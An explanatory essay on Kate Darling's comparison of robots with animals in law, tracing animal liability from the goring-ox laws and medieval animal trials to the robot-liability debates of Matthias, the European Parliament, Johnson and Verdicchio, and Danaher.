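# Kate Darling's comparison of robots with animals in questions of liability and responsibility

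## How the law has dealt with harm done by animals

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist trained in law and known for her work at the MIT Media Lab, argues that people reason badly about robots when they compare them with humans. She thinks they would do better to compare robots with animals, which also act on their own and cause harm that nobody intended. In her view, a person or company should be responsible for what a robot does, rather than the robot itself being put on trial, much as owners have been responsible for their livestock for nearly four thousand years.

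Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. A driver who dents a parked car, for example, owes its owner the cost of the repair. Usually the duty depends on fault. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, as when a shopkeeper leaves oil on the floor all morning and a customer slips. Strict liability applies even without fault, so a quarry firm that blasts rock must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it laid the charge. Under the known-danger rule, called scienter in the common law, the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knew it was dangerous. He may therefore owe nothing under this rule when a placid dog first bites someone, but a good deal if it bites again. Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product. If a kettle's handle snaps off because of a bad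 weld, the manufacturer must pay the person who is scalded.

### The goring ox

The idea that an owner's knowledge matters is very old. Three ancient bodies of law deal with an ox that gores: the laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian city-state, and of Hammurabi of Babylon, both from the early second millennium BC, and chapter 21 of Exodus. Harper's *Hammurabi's Code* is a 1904 translation of the Babylonian text, and USCCB's *Exodus* is the American Catholic bishops' version of the biblical one. St. Mary's University's *The Goring Ox* compares the payments for human deaths in shekels of silver, sixty of which made a mina.

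| What the ox did | Eshnunna 53–55 | Hammurabi 250–252 | Exodus 21:28–36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Killed another ox | Owners divide the price of the live ox and the carcass | No rule | Owners divide the price of the live ox and the carcass |
| Killed another ox, and its owner knew that it gored | No separate rule | No rule | Owner gives an ox for the ox and keeps the carcass |
| Killed a free person, with no earlier warning | No rule | No penalty | Ox stoned, owner free of blame |
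| Killed a free person after a warning | 40 shekels | 30 shekels | Ox stoned, owner put to death or fined |
| Killed a slave | 15 shekels, after a warning | 20 shekels, after a warning | Ox stoned, 30 shekels to the slave's owner |

Under Hammurabi's laws, if a bull gored a man to death while passing through the street, its owner owed nothing unless he had been warned that it gored. Once warned, he had to protect its horns or tie it up, and if he did neither and it killed a free man, he paid half a mina. In Eshnunna the authorities of the city ward gave the warning, and the warnings in Hammurabi's laws and Exodus were also formal. The warning made the most difference in Exodus, where an owner who would otherwise have been blameless faced execution, although a fine of no set amount could replace the death penalty.

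The ancient laws on goring oxen look like early negligence rules, since each mentions a precaution that the owner failed to take, but they may have been stricter. No text covers an owner who was warned, tied up his ox with good rope, and had it get loose anyway, and specialists disagree about whether he had to pay. If he did, the ancient rule was close to the known-danger rule of later common law, because he was liable for having been warned, even if he wasn't careless. The laws of Eshnunna used the same formula, with the same payments, for a vicious dog. They used a similar one for a sagging wall, except that an owner who ignored a warning about his wall faced a capital case before the king.

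Where one ox killed another, the laws of Eshnunna and Exodus split the loss between the owners. If both oxen were worth 20 shekels and the carcass sells for 4, the owners divide 24 shekels equally. Each loses 8 shekels, and nobody has to determine which ox started the fight. The rule works badly when the oxen differ in value. If a 40-shekel ox kills a 10-shekel one and the carcass sells for 2, the dead ox's owner receives 21 shekels, a profit of 11. Rabbinic law later fixed this by awarding half the damage, up to the value of the ox that gored.

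Only Exodus requires action against the ox itself. The community must stone it and may not eat the meat, and *The Goring Ox Again* (1974) points out that this applies whatever the status of the person killed. Stoning is an odd form of compensation, because it destroys a valuable animal that could have gone to the victim's family.

### Wild animals, dogs and fences

Later common law sorted animals by kind. Whoever keeps a tiger or an elephant is strictly liable for the harm it does, however tame it seems. In 1957 an English court held a circus liable after one of its elephants, frightened by a small dog, knocked down a booth with a performer inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the rule for wild animals depends on the species rather than the individual animal.

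Common law applied the known-danger rule to dogs, cattle and horses. Its popular name, the "one free bite" rule, is slightly wrong, because a keeper who has seen his dog lunge at postmen knows enough to be liable for its first bite. A victim who cannot prove that the keeper knew of the danger can generally still sue for negligence, for instance if the keeper left a gate open beside a school. The keeper's knowledge is hard to prove, since a stranger bitten by the dog does not know its history. Many American states have therefore passed dog-bite statutes that drop the knowledge requirement. Under California's statute, the owner is liable for a bite in a public place, or on private property where the victim had a right to be, even if the dog had never shown any viciousness.

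Under German law, an animal keeper's liability depends on what the animal is for. Section 833 of the Civil Code makes keepers strictly liable for the injuries and damage their animals do. Since 1908, the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his occupation, business or subsistence has been exempt if he proves that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that the harm would have happened even with such care. A family is therefore liable if its pet dog knocks over a cyclist, but a farmer may not be if his dairy cow does the same after breaking through a sound fence that he checked regularly.

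Legal systems have disagreed about which neighbour should fence against straying livestock. English common law put the duty on the animals' owner. If his cattle wandered into a neighbour's corn, he paid for the damage even if he had not been careless. Much of the American West instead adopted the open-range rule, under which cattle may roam and landowners who want to keep them out must build a fence. In Colorado, for example, a landowner generally recovers for damage by stray cattle only if he had put up a lawful fence. The choice of rule depended on the land's main use and on who could fence it more cheaply, and legislatures tended to favour ranchers where ranching came first.

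None of these rules depends on whether the animal deserved blame. For several centuries, though, European courts also held proceedings that looked very much like attempts to decide whether an animal was to blame.

### Animals in the dock

English law dealt with dogs and oxen that killed people through the deodand (Butler, 2018). When a coroner's inquest found that a thing had caused a death, the owner forfeited it, or more often its value, to the king, who was supposed to spend the money on charity. The same rule covered runaway wagons and falling branches, and it applied regardless of fault. The forfeiture could be a serious loss. Butler retells a miracle story in which a couple hid their own son's body for fear of losing their oxen.

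In continental Europe, courts tried the animals themselves. Girgen (2003), in *The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals*, distinguishes two kinds of procedure. Secular courts tried individual domestic animals, mostly pigs, for killing or injuring people. Church courts brought proceedings against whole populations of wild animals, such as rats, moles, weevils and locusts, for eating crops. The oldest reliably documented church case was against moles in the Valley of Aosta in 824, and the oldest secular case with a surviving record was against a pig near Paris in 1266. The standard list contains more than 191 prosecutions and excommunications and is certainly incomplete.

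In the best-recorded secular case, a court in Savigny, France, convicted a sow in January 1457 of killing a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin, and sentenced her to hang by the hind feet. Her six piglets, which had blood on them, were tried with her. Sykes (2011), in *Human Drama, Animal Trials*, writes that the court let them off because there was no positive proof that they had taken part; Girgen writes that it was partly because of their youth and their mother's bad example. The court wanted their owner to stand surety for their future conduct. Three weeks later he refused, and the piglets went to the local noblewoman as ownerless property.

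Officials followed procedures close to those they used for people. A jailer at Pont de Larche in 1408 charged the same daily rate for a pig's board as for a man's, and at Falaise in 1386 the hangman received new gloves for executing a sow. Details like these survive because people had to be paid. *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France* (MacGregor, 2019) draws on receipts connected with such executions in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Receipts are good evidence of who paid the hangman and on whose authority, but they are poor evidence of motive and do not always prove that a full trial came before the execution.

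Church proceedings aimed instead to make the pests leave. After a complaint, the judge sent someone to inspect the damage and ordered public prayers. If the prayers failed, he summoned the animals and appointed a lawyer for them. The animals did not come and usually lost by default. The judge then ordered them off the land, often within six days. If they stayed, the church pronounced an anathema, a formal curse.

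According to Girgen, defence counsel argued for delay, denied that the court had jurisdiction over animals, or justified what the animals had done. Bartholomew Chassenée, later a senior French judge, made his name by delaying the case against the rats of Autun in 1522. He argued that one summons could not reach rats living in so many villages, so the court had a second read out in every parish. When the rats still did not appear, he pleaded that the journey was long and that cats made it dangerous. Other lawyers argued that a summons to an animal was void, since it implied that the animal had reason and will and so could commit a crime.

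Arguing that the animals were justified worked better than one might expect. In the sixteenth century, counsel for the weevils ravaging the vineyards of Saint Julien argued from Genesis that God had made animals before people and given them every green plant to eat. The villagers offered the weevils a plot of their own. The weevils' lawyer rejected it as too barren, and the judge sent experts to inspect the land. The outcome is unknown because vermin have destroyed the last page of the record. At Stelvio in 1519, the judge gave the animals on trial safe conduct and allowed fourteen extra days to the pregnant and the very young.

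Girgen says that animals had defence counsel in both church and secular courts. Sykes says that in secular courts they usually had none, like poor human defendants, though the judge would hear evidence on both sides. The famous defences come from church cases, which fits Sykes's account better.

The courts generally treated owners as blameless. An owner lost his pig, though he was occasionally compensated. In 1499, however, a court near Chartres fined Jehan Delalande and his wife eighteen francs after a pig killed a child, because they had neglected the child while it was in their care, not because they owned the pig. Later in the sixteenth century, some courts began to act against owners directly. When the court at Senlis condemned a sow in 1567 for killing a baby, it also forbade the inhabitants to let such animals run unguarded, under threat of a fine or corporal punishment.

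### Why hold a trial?

Historians don't agree on why courts tried animals. One possibility, for which there is evidence, is that people believed the animals were guilty. Butler cites Chassenée, who argued in his published opinions of 1531 that animals know right from wrong because they hide what they have done and show fear when someone finds out. In 1379, after three sows killed a swineherd's son, a French court condemned the rest of two herds as accomplices, reasoning that their cries had shown approval. In 1750, a court acquitted a donkey in a bestiality case after the local prior and leading villagers signed a certificate of her good character.

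But the jurisdiction argument shows that lawyers could state the opposite view, and so could theologians. Thomas Aquinas held that animals carry out God's will and that cursing them was blasphemous. The bestiality cases also count against it, because the killings are hard to describe as punishment for guilt. Girgen notes that courts generally regarded the animals as innocent participants but killed them anyway, and destroyed the trial papers with them to erase the memory of the act.

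Several scholars read the animal trials as cleansing rituals that restored a disturbed order. In Sykes's summary, the legal scholar Paul Schiff Berman holds that a trial turned a random, horrible death into a story with a culprit and an ending. The animal lawyer Steven Wise thinks that when a pig killed a human, it reversed the God-given ranking of creatures, and that the trial restored it. Ancient Athenian law similarly provided for proceedings against animals and even stones that had killed someone, to rid the community of pollution, though nobody can have thought a stone was wicked. But Athens was distant in time and place from fifteenth-century Burgundy, and Girgen concedes there is no direct evidence that any such animal trial took place in Athens.

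Sykes raises a better objection to Wise. If the trials were meant to put animals back in their place, a public killing would have been enough, and medieval towns held many of them. Ypres threw cats from a tower every year without charging them with anything. Ritual explains why animals were executed in public better than it explains why they had lawyers.

The remaining explanation is that trials displayed a court's power. Esther Cohen, a historian of medieval French law whom Sykes discusses at length, argues that the right to try animals was proof of human lordship over them. E. P. Evans, whose compilation supplied most of the cases that English-language writers know, observed more cynically that the church could explain either outcome. If the insects left, the church could claim that its curse had worked, and if they stayed, it could blame the people's sins, perhaps their slowness in paying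 tithes.

The secular records support a narrower version of this idea, in which the audience was rival authorities. In 1314 officers of the Count of Valois hanged a bull that had killed a man at Moisy. A religious order with rights over the village appealed, and the higher court ruled that the bull had deserved to die but that the count's men had no power to try it there. The abbey of Moyen-Montier customarily handed over condemned people naked. When it handed over a pig tied with a cord in 1572, it had the clerk record that the cord did not affect the abbot's right to deliver humans naked. This pattern may partly reflect which records survived, since courts had every reason to keep papers about their own powers and little reason to record what a crowd felt. Still, people plainly cared about jurisdiction. In 1576 the hangman of Schweinfurt, without waiting for a judge, hanged a sow that had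 mauled a carpenter's child. The town took this as an insult to its magistrates, and he had to flee and never dared to return.

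## Early proposals to treat robots like animals, and the first objections, 2004 to 2019

Most rules on animals make a person pay for harm the animal causes, without anyone having to decide whether the animal was to blame. It was less clear that robots would fit such rules. Early in the 21st century, some philosophers and lawyers began to worry that a machine able to learn could cause harm for which no person could fairly be held responsible.

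### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of this worry comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, started from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator along with the instructions. A person who lights a candle is therefore responsible if it burns down a house, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one who lights a candle expects that.

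Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect it and correct the mistakes, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as facts or rules, so its trainer can find out what it will do only by testing it. Some machines also keep learning after they are sold, by trying out actions and adjusting to the results. This makes the earlier tests out of date, and mistakes are an unavoidable part of learning this way.

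In one of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. The parents never told it to gallop, and the maker could not have known that it would. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them, and he called this the responsibility gap. He did not expect society to close the gap by giving up the machines, because simpler programs could not do jobs such as traffic control or planetary exploration.

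The argument is stronger for blame than for liability. Matthias mostly treated the two together, but strict liability has never depended on control over the particular event. A tiger's keeper must pay for a bite even though nobody can predict when it will happen. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that tort law developed strict liability partly to deal with complicated technology, where causes and foreseeability are hard to prove.

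Matthias came close to conceding this in two footnotes. In one, he allowed that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings about its dangers, but he set this aside as a different point. In the other, he dismissed statistical predictions, for example that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, because they cannot rule out an error. An insurer can still use such predictions to set a premium.

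Peter Asaro of the New School in New York argued in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016) that the law could manage unpredictability alone by making whoever introduces it pay. The difficulty comes when an unpredictable machine also acts on its own, but a victim can't sue it. If a man uses a hammer as a weapon, he is liable rather than the hammer's maker. If a machine does harm because of something it learned after the sale, there may be no user to hold liable. Asaro compared the makers of such machines to parents, who may be liable for what their small children do but usually not for what their adult children do, because adults are legal agents. A robot could similarly move beyond its maker's control, but without ever becoming a legal agent.

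### Making the robot liable

One answer was electronic personhood, a proposed legal status that would make a robot itself liable, so that a victim could sue it. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a neighbour's window to take cleaning supplies. The law distinguishes subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which do not. A company is a subject, while dogs and robots are objects, so the neighbour can sue the robot's owner or maker but not the robot.

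The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* made the idea famous in February 2017. Parliament reasoned much as Matthias had. It held that the traditional rules would fail once robots made autonomous decisions, because those rules would not identify who should pay. In paragraph 59 it called on the European Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions", and it listed six. Five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. The most advanced autonomous ones, at least, could then become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that this personality might also apply wherever robots made autonomous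 decisions or dealt independently with third parties.

Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider the idea of "electronic persons", and in the same resolution it stated that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Some scholars overstated this, including Cofone (2018), who in *Servers and Waiters* called the resolution a declaration that robots are "electronic persons". Parliament also suggested that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Matthias would have expected the opposite for a machine that kept learning, though Parliament did warn against confusing what a trainer had taught a robot with what the robot had taught itself.

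The resolution was not binding. The law firm Dentons explained that Parliament was using its power to request a proposal for a directive, and that the Commission could refuse if it gave reasons. The Commission replied on 16 May 2017. According to the National Law Review, it was already evaluating the product liability directive and would also look at liability rules based on who could best manage a risk. It declined to set up the robotics agency that Parliament wanted and proposed an advisory body instead. The initiatives described in the Review do not include electronic personhood.

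Even before the vote, a study commissioned by Parliament had called the proposal unhelpful and inappropriate, Out-Law News reported in *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. In 2019 an independent expert group set up by the Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. According to CR-online's summary (2019), the group found no need to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing people or bodies could and should answer for the harm. The lawyers' blog Inside Privacy noted a practical difficulty the group had raised, that someone would have to give the system funds of its own.

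The main problem with electronic personhood is money. Suppose a delivery firm registers each of its robots as an electronic person with €5,000 of its own, and one of them breaks a cyclist's hip. If the robot alone is liable, the cyclist can recover only €5,000, and the firm keeps the rest of its assets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) warned that electronic personhood would give people an incentive to shift risk onto robots in this way, and he thought the gap it was meant to fill was often exaggerated. A large compulsory fund would protect the cyclist, but the robot's personhood would then add little. Darling also came to reject robot personhood.

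Chesterman made a related point about punishment. A public authority can have a vicious dog put down, or take a faulty car off the road, without finding either guilty of anything. It could recall a dangerous robot on the same basis, without the kind of trial the court at Savigny gave the sow.

### Making the owner liable

The other answer was to keep treating the robot as an object and hold a person liable for it, as with an animal. This answer relies on the animal analogy, which compares robots with animals instead of humans. The leading early paper applying it to liability was "Robots as Animals", which Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu presented at a robotics conference in 2009. They proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is.

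Under this rule, a family that left the galloping AIBO running in a room full of toddlers would probably have to pay for a visiting child's injuries, but not if it had watched the robot carefully and had no reason to expect it to gallop. If the robot galloped because of a bad design, the child's parents could bring a product liability claim against the maker, even if the owner had supervised it carefully. If the owner was careful and the robot had no defect, the child would get no compensation. This is the case Matthias had in mind, so a negligence rule narrows the responsibility gap without closing it.

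Strict liability would close this gap, at least for compensation. Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, proposed it for owners of self-driving cars, arguing that the law should treat these cars like dogs because both are property and can act independently. Their proposal is closer to the American dog-bite statutes than to the older known-danger rule. The 2009 paper and the 2013 article thus draw different rules from much the same comparison. Treating a robot like a dog does not settle whether a careful owner must pay, because legal systems have never agreed on that for dogs.

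In 2010, Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, joined by Gomez, put more weight on the difference between dangerous and safe robots, and suggested that the law might ban or restrict the dangerous kind, as it does with some dogs. Asaro considered a similar division, with some advanced systems counting as wild animals and others as domesticated, but asked how anyone would know that a system was domesticated and would stay so. The law can classify tigers by species because a tiger remains a tiger, but a machine that keeps learning might turn into something else after its owner brings it home. Asaro also feared that the prospect of large and uncertain damages would keep useful machines off the market, whereas Duffy and Hopkins thought that strict liability for owners need not slow the spread of self-driving cars. The effect of liability probably depends on whether insurers can estimate the risk, which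 they can do far better for a million similar cars than for a handful of experimental robots.

The wild-animal version still has supporters. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A user who released one "into the wild" would be strictly liable, like the keeper of an escaped animal of a dangerous species.

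### The objection that robots are products

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and her co-author Mario Verdicchio rejected the whole approach in "Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals" (2018). The paper appeared three years before *The New Breed*, so they were objecting to the form of argument that Darling later used, not to her book. ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from Johnson's research project, lists the similarities that Johnson and Verdicchio accepted. Robots and animals are both unlike us, people can get attached to them and train them, and both can help or hurt people.

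Johnson and Verdicchio agreed that makers and owners should answer for what robots do, and that negligence and strict liability were the right sort of rules, but they disagreed about the reason. They wrote that these rules apply to robots "simply because they are manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability", and that a comparison with dogs or horses adds nothing useful.

They gave two grounds for this. The first was knowledge, because humans create a robot entirely, understand its circuits completely and write its software, and even a robot that learns depends on people to set it up and train it. The second was the kind of influence people have, because a horse's owner can only train an animal that already exists, whereas a robot's maker also designs the robot.

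The point about influence matters in practice because horses have no designer, so animal law offers little guidance on bad design and mainly concerns the keeper's responsibility. Someone who applies the law of horses to a robot vacuum cleaner will therefore tend to look first at the householder, who cannot read its code and may not know that the maker recently changed it. Product liability law starts instead with the firm that could have built the machine differently.

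The philosopher John Sullins had compared machines with dogs in asking when a robot is a moral agent, meaning one that can understand and act on moral reasons and so can fairly be blamed. In an essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, other writers also objected that a machine, unlike a dog, is a direct product of human engineering. They argued that the comparison was a poor reason to place part of the moral responsibility on the robot. The animal analogy therefore does not automatically lead to human responsibility, since Sullins had used it to assign some of that responsibility to the robot.

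### Danaher's reply

In September 2019, the legal philosopher John Danaher answered Johnson and Verdicchio in *Are robots like animals?*, a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He mentioned Darling only for her separate argument that cruelty to robots might encourage cruelty in general. On liability, he defended the animal analogy with the example of a horse that breaks loose and runs through a farmers' market. Even the best trainer cannot control a horse all the time, but that does not free the owner from liability.

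Danaher thought that the usefulness of the example of horses depends on whom one is arguing with. If someone claims that a maker should not pay because its robot acted on its own, one can reply that horses also act on their own and their owners still pay. This reply works because it needs only one clear case in which the law holds someone responsible for an animal they could not fully control. But Danaher needs to show more than this. A horse has an owner but no maker, so the example doesn't show which of the people around a robot should pay.

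He was also unconvinced that it matters whether a thing is natural or artificial, since engineers inherit techniques and materials from earlier generations, and people have bred domesticated animals selectively for centuries. He is right that the label settles nothing, but courts still have good reason to care that a robot maker has more direct control over the product than a breeder does. A breeder can favour calm dogs and hope for calm puppies, while a robot maker can cap the machine's speed at walking pace before selling it.

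Danaher's best reply is to Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that makers have complete knowledge of their robots. He points out that large teams build robots from hardware and software that other people made, and that some of the software is opaque even to experts. The claim is more plausible for a robot's circuits than for its behaviour, which is what injures people. Matthias had explained years earlier why someone can know every part of a neural network and still be unable to predict what it will do.

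Danaher also argued that, in any case, detailed knowledge does not create responsibility. Biologists have mapped the genes and nerve cells of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, and nobody holds them responsible for what it does. This example is weaker, because the biologists did not build or sell the worm. If biologists altered some worms and released them in a farmer's field, what they knew about the worms would matter a great deal.

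Danaher's last argument draws on an experiment by the Spanish neuroscientist José Delgado, who implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop the animal as it charged at him in a bullring. People can therefore have a great deal of control over animals if they want it. The law could, in principle, make every dog owner carry a similar device, which would prevent many bites. Danaher thought the main reason we do not require this is probably that it would be cruel. If so, the control that the law demands of a keeper depends partly on the animal's moral status, meaning whether its interests count for their own sake. The question of who is responsible for robots is then tied to whether robots have moral status.

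This is the most original of his replies, and he is right that the two questions are connected. But for the robots of 2019, the connection supported Johnson and Verdicchio's argument more than his. They held that robots do not suffer, and if that is correct, a remote off-switch is not cruel. Dentons reported that the 2017 resolution already envisaged a code of conduct under which designers would keep humans in final control, for example with emergency kill switches. The law can then require much more control from a robot's maker than from a dog's owner, and excuse the maker much less.

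Danaher disputed the claim that robots could never suffer. He argued that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another being's feelings, and that a robot should have moral status if it consistently behaved as if it were sentient and none of its behaviour suggested otherwise. He did not say that any existing robot met this standard.

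## Darling's argument in The New Breed

Darling's *The New Breed* (2021) applies the animal analogy to work, companionship and responsibility. The third chapter, "Trespassers: Assigning Responsibility for Autonomous Decisions", covers responsibility. She concludes that people should answer for what robots do, which is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's earlier view. She adds an explanation of why others resist this conclusion. She thinks people unconsciously compare robots with humans, which leads them to ask whether the robot itself is at fault.

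### From oxen to robots

Darling made the argument partly in the book and partly in interviews about it. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Animals, like robots, can sense, make their own decisions, act on the world and learn, and they are sometimes unpredictable.
2. People have used animals for thousands of years anyway, and the animals have sometimes caused harm that nobody expected.
3. Lawmakers found ways to make people answer for this harm.
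4. Unexpected harm by a machine that acts on its own is therefore an old kind of problem.
5. So a robot's makers and owners are not excused merely because it did something they did not foresee, and nobody needs to hold the robot itself responsible.

In a 2021 Science Friday radio interview, *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots*, Darling discussed the psychologist B. F. Skinner's cancelled project to guide missiles with pigeons. She said one could call it the first autonomous missile system. If a pigeon had steered a missile into the wrong ship, few people would have thought to blame the pigeon.

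Her claim about lawmakers is too strong, however. She told Science Friday that people had "always found ways to assign responsibility to the humans" when an ox wandered into the street and unexpectedly gored someone. But Hammurabi's laws gave the victim's family nothing in such a case, because the owner paid only if he had been warned about the ox. Exodus also cleared an owner who had not been warned. Rules that make even a careful and unsuspecting keeper pay, such as the common-law rule on tigers, fit her argument much better.

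The ancient laws support a weaker claim. The owner of an ox could not escape liability by arguing that the ox had acted on its own, but he could if he had not been warned about it. A robot's maker might also plead ignorance, and may well be telling the truth if the robot learns after it is sold.

It also matters how unexpected the harm is. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argued that American courts would adapt well enough to driverless cars, since they had coped with new technology for hundreds of years. They had even decided that a salvage company can take exclusive possession of a shipwreck by visiting it with a robot submarine. But the article described the question of what to do about kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen as "truly baffling".

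Dogs rarely cause kinds of harm that nobody foresaw. An owner cannot tell when his dog will bite, but everyone knows that dogs bite. Suppose a household robot learns to save electricity by switching off appliances, and one night it switches off a lodger's breathing machine. A legislature could make someone strictly liable for this, but it would find little guidance in the law of oxen, because oxen have hurt people in the same few ways for four thousand years.

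### The comparison with the animal trials

Darling uses the animal trials as a warning. She told Science Friday that people now find it ridiculous to try a pig because they know that animals cannot follow human morals. Yet some people blame a robot or an algorithm, and propose either holding robots accountable for unexpected harm or programming human morals into them. According to an InsideHook profile, one proposal she criticizes is a European Parliament committee's 2016 suggestion, a forerunner of the 2017 resolution, that robots rather than their creators should be liable. She thinks that courts stopped trying animals because animals cannot bear human responsibility, and that robots cannot bear it either.

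ZDNet's review of *The New Breed* mentions cases in the book ranging from pigs and weevils to an elephant in Tennessee in 1916. Darling told Science Friday that animal trials had juries and defence attorneys and followed the same rules as human trials. This oversimplifies the history, because the famous defence lawyers appeared in church proceedings against pests, not in the murder trials of pigs. More importantly, historians disagree about whether the courts thought the animals were guilty.

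Part of Darling's argument does not depend on why courts tried animals. A pig cannot understand why it is wrong to kill a child, so it makes no sense to blame one, even if the court at Savigny believed otherwise in 1457. The same is true of any robot that cannot understand this. Darling needs the history only to suggest that people who want to hold robots liable are repeating an old mistake. But if courts hanged pigs to assert their jurisdiction or to calm a frightened village, they were not mistaken about the minds of pigs. Likewise, a parliament could give robots a legal status for practical reasons without being mistaken about their minds.

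It is also unclear whether the trials ended because people realised that animals could not be responsible. Defence lawyers were already arguing that animals had no reason or will, but the trials still continued.

The trials are a better warning about owners. Courts generally treated the owner of a killer pig as blameless, so the pig was publicly executed and the owner lost nothing else. Something similar could happen with robots if the authorities publicly scrapped a dangerous machine while the company went on selling the same model. This is close to what Darling fears. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *The New Breed* (2021), she cautions against letting companies escape responsibility by claiming that "the robot did it".

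But people could always punish an animal without excusing its owner. Under Exodus, the community stoned the ox and also executed or fined an owner who had ignored a warning. A legislature could likewise order a dangerous robot destroyed and make the company pay.

### Personhood without blame

Electronic personhood is harder to compare with a pig trial, because a legal person does not have to be a moral agent. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and pay its debts, and a customer can sue it without proving that it understands right and wrong. Lawmakers have also assigned liability without granting legal personhood. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) cites the political scientist Joshua Gellers, who found precedents in the Old Testament and in Greek, Roman and Germanic law for assigning some kinds of liability to ships, slaves and animals.

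In a passage that InsideHook quotes, Darling argues that turning machines into moral agents is not the only way to deal with the harm they do. But the European Parliament wanted electronic persons to pay for the damage they caused, and they would not need to be moral agents to do that. If a robot's legal status is only a way to set money aside for its victims, the robot's inability to follow human morals is not a reason to reject that status.

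Darling's worry about companies still applies, because a firm that could give each delivery robot €5,000 and owe nothing more would have the excuse she doesn't want companies to have. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if needed, but says any limit on liability should be transparent and subject to the rules that already bind other companies.

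*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* calls this kind of status fictional personhood, and points out that it works only through people who already exist. In one of its examples, the law treats a religious object as a person, and certain people become its caretakers and can sue on its behalf. A robot with this status would similarly need people to manage its money and instruct its lawyers. Darling is therefore right that people should remain answerable, but the danger of an underfunded robot is a better reason than the animal trials.

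Her comparison of the animal trials with programming morals into robots is weaker. An engineer who programs a robot to stop when a child comes near is doing roughly what an owner does when training a dog not to jump up at visitors, rather than passing judgment on the robot.

Darling also objects to programmed morals on practical grounds. In their review essay *The New Breed*, Grommé, Odendaal and Ten Berge (2023) observe that her approach fits poorly with putting "simple ethical rules" into the technology. A *New Scientist* review, also titled *The New Breed*, reports that she considers the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, such as the rule that a robot must not harm a human, impractical because people do not know how to code ethics. This objection is about engineering and does not affect who should pay, since even a robot that followed ethical rules well would have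 got them from its maker.

The comparison makes more sense as a warning that people might blame the robot after an accident. If a firm advertises its robot as ethical and the robot then hurts someone, customers may feel that the robot should have known better, and the firm would have little reason to correct them.

### Horses and self-driving cars

Darling applied the argument to self-driving cars when Science Friday asked whether carmakers should be responsible for what the cars decide. She said the danger was that people would blame the car, or a driver who had been told to watch the road 100% of the time while the machine did 99% of the work. She argued that people who compare the car with a horse will have a very different sense of who should be accountable, and she wanted them to look to the manufacturer or the trainer.

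As with Danaher's runaway horse, the comparison is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it does not show who should pay. In a self-driving car, the person most like a horse's rider is the driver, whom Darling wants to protect.

To hold the manufacturer responsible, Darling has to rely on the fact that people design robots, unlike horses. According to the *New Scientist* review of *The New Breed*, she says it could be easier to assign blame for robots because people create and train them. She is right, but Johnson and Verdicchio had already made much the same point against the animal analogy.

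### Rules and measures from animal law

According to InsideHook, Darling argues that people have responded to harm by animals in many ways over thousands of years and should treat harm by robots with the same nuance. She does not propose a single rule for all robots. The *New Scientist* review of *The New Breed* notes that her precedents run from Hammurabi's laws on goring oxen to modern laws on pit bulls. SoBrief's unofficial online summary of the book also mentions the different fencing rules of England and the American West, and the different treatment of wild and domesticated animals.

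Rules like those on fencing might apply to robots. A firm that sends delivery robots along a crowded pavement is like a farmer who keeps cattle beside other people's corn, so it might have to pay for whatever the robots hit. On a remote farm worked by driverless tractors, a trespasser who climbed over a fence with warning signs might be responsible for his own safety.

Grommé and colleagues list four measures that Darling offers for robots, and note that owners or producers are largely responsible for them. They do not say which animal rule inspired each measure, but all four have fairly close counterparts in rules about animals.

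| Measure | A counterpart for animals | What it could mean for robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics commissions | The ward authorities of Eshnunna, who warned the owner of a goring ox | A public body collects accident reports and warns owners about a dangerous model |
| Owner or operator licences | Licences to keep a dog or a dangerous wild animal | A firm needs a licence to run delivery robots on pavements |
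| Disclosure of risks | A seller tells the buyer that a horse kicks | A maker tells buyers that its robot cannot detect glass doors |
| Mandatory training | Compulsory courses for dog owners, which Switzerland required from 2008 to 2016 | Warehouse staff take a course before they work beside a robot |

These measures would mainly prevent accidents. They might also help a victim prove negligence, for instance by showing that the operator had no licence, but they do not determine who pays when everyone has followed the rules.

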